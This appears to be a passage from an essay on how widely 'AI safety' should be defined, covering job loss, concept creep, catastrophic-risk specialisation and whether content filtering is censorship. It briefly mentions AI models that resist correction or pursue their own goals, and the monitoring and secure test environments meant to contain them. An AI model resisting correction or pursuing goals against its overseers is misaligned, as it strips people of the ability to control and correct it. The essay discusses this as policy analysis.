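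Harding and Kirk-Giannini list economic harm among the subjects of AI safety. But they also say that safety research takes it for granted that an outcome is harmful. Whether the bookkeepers' job losses are harmful is the main point in dispute, since other people benefit from them. A study of how to slow job losses could therefore be AI safety research, while the argument over whether to slow them belongs to economics and political philosophy.

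Job loss from AI could count as a safety problem if it were large enough. Hazra and colleagues cite the argument that if AI replaced human labour, people could lose much of their influence over society as well as their wages. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work might have less reason to listen to them. Job loss would then be part of a loss of human control, which even people who care only about catastrophe regard as a safety problem. Employment figures from 2026 show no job loss on that scale.

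### Can a definition this broad set priorities?

"Concept creep" is a term from psychology for the way ideas about harm expand. In the 1970s "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It now also includes adults' behaviour at work, online messages and single incidents. The wider meaning helped people recognise mistreatment they had overlooked, but it can also make severe cases seem trivial. Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of AI safety has expanded in the same way, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and to milder ones such as reduced mental wellbeing. They count existential risk as part of this expansion too. They don't take a side on whether the expansion is good overall.

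If stereotyped pictures and engineered pandemics both count as safety problems, a company could spend a year fixing the pictures and report excellent progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition doesn't treat all harms as equal. Work on catastrophes would still come first wherever it prevented the most harm, but its proponents would have to show that it did.

Medicine shows that a broad field can still put serious harms first. It covers both sprained ankles and heart attacks, and emergency departments treat the heart attacks first. But hospitals have triage rules and staff who are accountable for applying them. AI companies have few comparable rules outside their frameworks for catastrophic risk, so whether a broad definition of AI safety can do the same depends on the ranking of harms that accompanies it.

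A broad definition also needs limits on how much harm is acceptable. François and colleagues want each sector to set its own thresholds for acceptable risk. Without thresholds, no car, medicine or chatbot would count as safe, and the word "safe" would not help people choose between products.

### Do other laws and specialists already handle these harms?

The objection from air law also applies to job loss, which economists, trade unions and unemployment offices know more about than people who test chatbots do. The Writers Guild of America, for instance, has used collective bargaining to deal with AI's effects on scriptwriting, and it did not need to call the technology unsafe to do so.

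In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that current law is ill-equipped to prevent or respond to many of AI's threats to human rights. The committee wants a single AI regulator and protections that cover the whole supply chain. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists problems that include the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, uncertain legal liability and the lack of an effective remedy. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that present law is enough. But the committee argues from human rights, so its findings support new legislation more than a new meaning of "safety".

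Another answer, from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, is that a project can belong to more than one field. A study of biased hiring could be both equality research and AI safety research, with lawyers supplying the standard and engineers testing the model against it. But two groups with overlapping duties can each assume that the other is acting, much as OpenAI and Sama each pointed to the other as responsible for the labellers' care.

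### Should catastrophic risks have their own field?

Some people who fear human extinction think that broadening the term "AI safety" has already done damage. A founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as self-driving cars that crash. According to this account, the term then became so general that they popularised another, "AI existential safety", for their original concern.

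Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how the two sides see each other and warn that both pictures are stereotypes. People who worry about uncontrollable AI compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Their critics answer that talk of extinction diverts money and attention. They add that if "safety" refers only to extinction, biased policing no longer counts as a threat to the safety of the people it targets. Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel comes partly from a factual disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who puts the chance near zero won't see why it needs its own field.

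Events since then support those who take the danger of catastrophic harm seriously. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders of top AI companies published warnings that fed public fears of runaway systems, according to Domino and Weedon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had suspected that work on catastrophic harms would turn out to have no more merit than other work. That looks less likely now, but their principle of ranking projects by the harm they prevent still holds, and it would direct more effort to catastrophes than they expected.

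*Whose Safety?* found that few safety papers address catastrophic risk, which supporters of a separate field can also cite as evidence that a broad field might neglect it. Specialists also need their own methods, because containing a model that resists correction has little in common with employment law. However, Hazra and colleagues argue that a catastrophe could build up gradually through damaged economies and institutions, and researchers who looked only for a sudden disaster might miss it.

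Specialist groups within a broad field, like cancer research within medicine, seem a sensible compromise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their argument doesn't require this, because two teams can share results and still be good at different things.

### Critics who call filtering censorship

Other critics object to filtering itself, however safety is defined. They consider "filtering" a euphemism for censorship, because a few companies decide what everyone else may ask for. Few people now defend the Hays Code, an earlier form of private censorship under which Hollywood restricted what its own films could show. At least one Chinese image generator has rejected prompts that contain the word "democracy".

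Automated rules also have to rely on proxies such as particular words. TikTok users responded to its filters by inventing substitutes for sensitive terms. The filters did not make users more polite, and the substitutes made videos about sex education and war harder for outsiders to find. Some critics suspect that companies say "safety" when they mean protection from lawsuits and bad publicity.

A filtered chatbot restricts people less than a ban on speech does, since users can still write and publish the text themselves. The censorship objection is also weak when the output has a victim. A woman who doesn't want strangers to make nude images from her photograph isn't suppressing anyone's opinion. The objection is much stronger for disputed history and politics, as when a model refused to translate remarks about Dokdo, and it grows stronger as more people get their information from a few chatbots.

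A broad definition of AI safety could make censorship worse, because a company that counts offence and misinformation as safety failures has more reasons to block content. But a company can call something a harm without filtering it, and some harms, such as underpaying data workers, can be addressed without censoring anyone.

People who fear dangerous AI complain instead that filters do nothing about the danger and discredit the word "safety". A filter can hide a model's abilities without changing them. If the public mostly encounters "AI safety" as a chatbot that refuses to swear, it may ignore warnings about systems that nobody can control. In the post on "alignment" and "safety", a former institute director describes a political version of this problem, accusing the Trump administration and technology interests of conflating AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment,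 killer robots and extinction. The former director isn't sure how well this has worked, but thinks it led some people to switch to the term "AI security".

The first half of the complaint is too sweeping. Anthropic's weapons filter held up well against paid testers, and help with a biological weapon is dangerous by any standard. An ordinary content filter does much less against a model that pursues its own goals, and for that developers need monitoring and secure test environments. The second half is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Companies could avoid much of the risk by naming each protection after what it does, such as a weapons filter or a ban on editing photographs of strangers, and by saying when a rule exists mainly to protect them from lawsuits.
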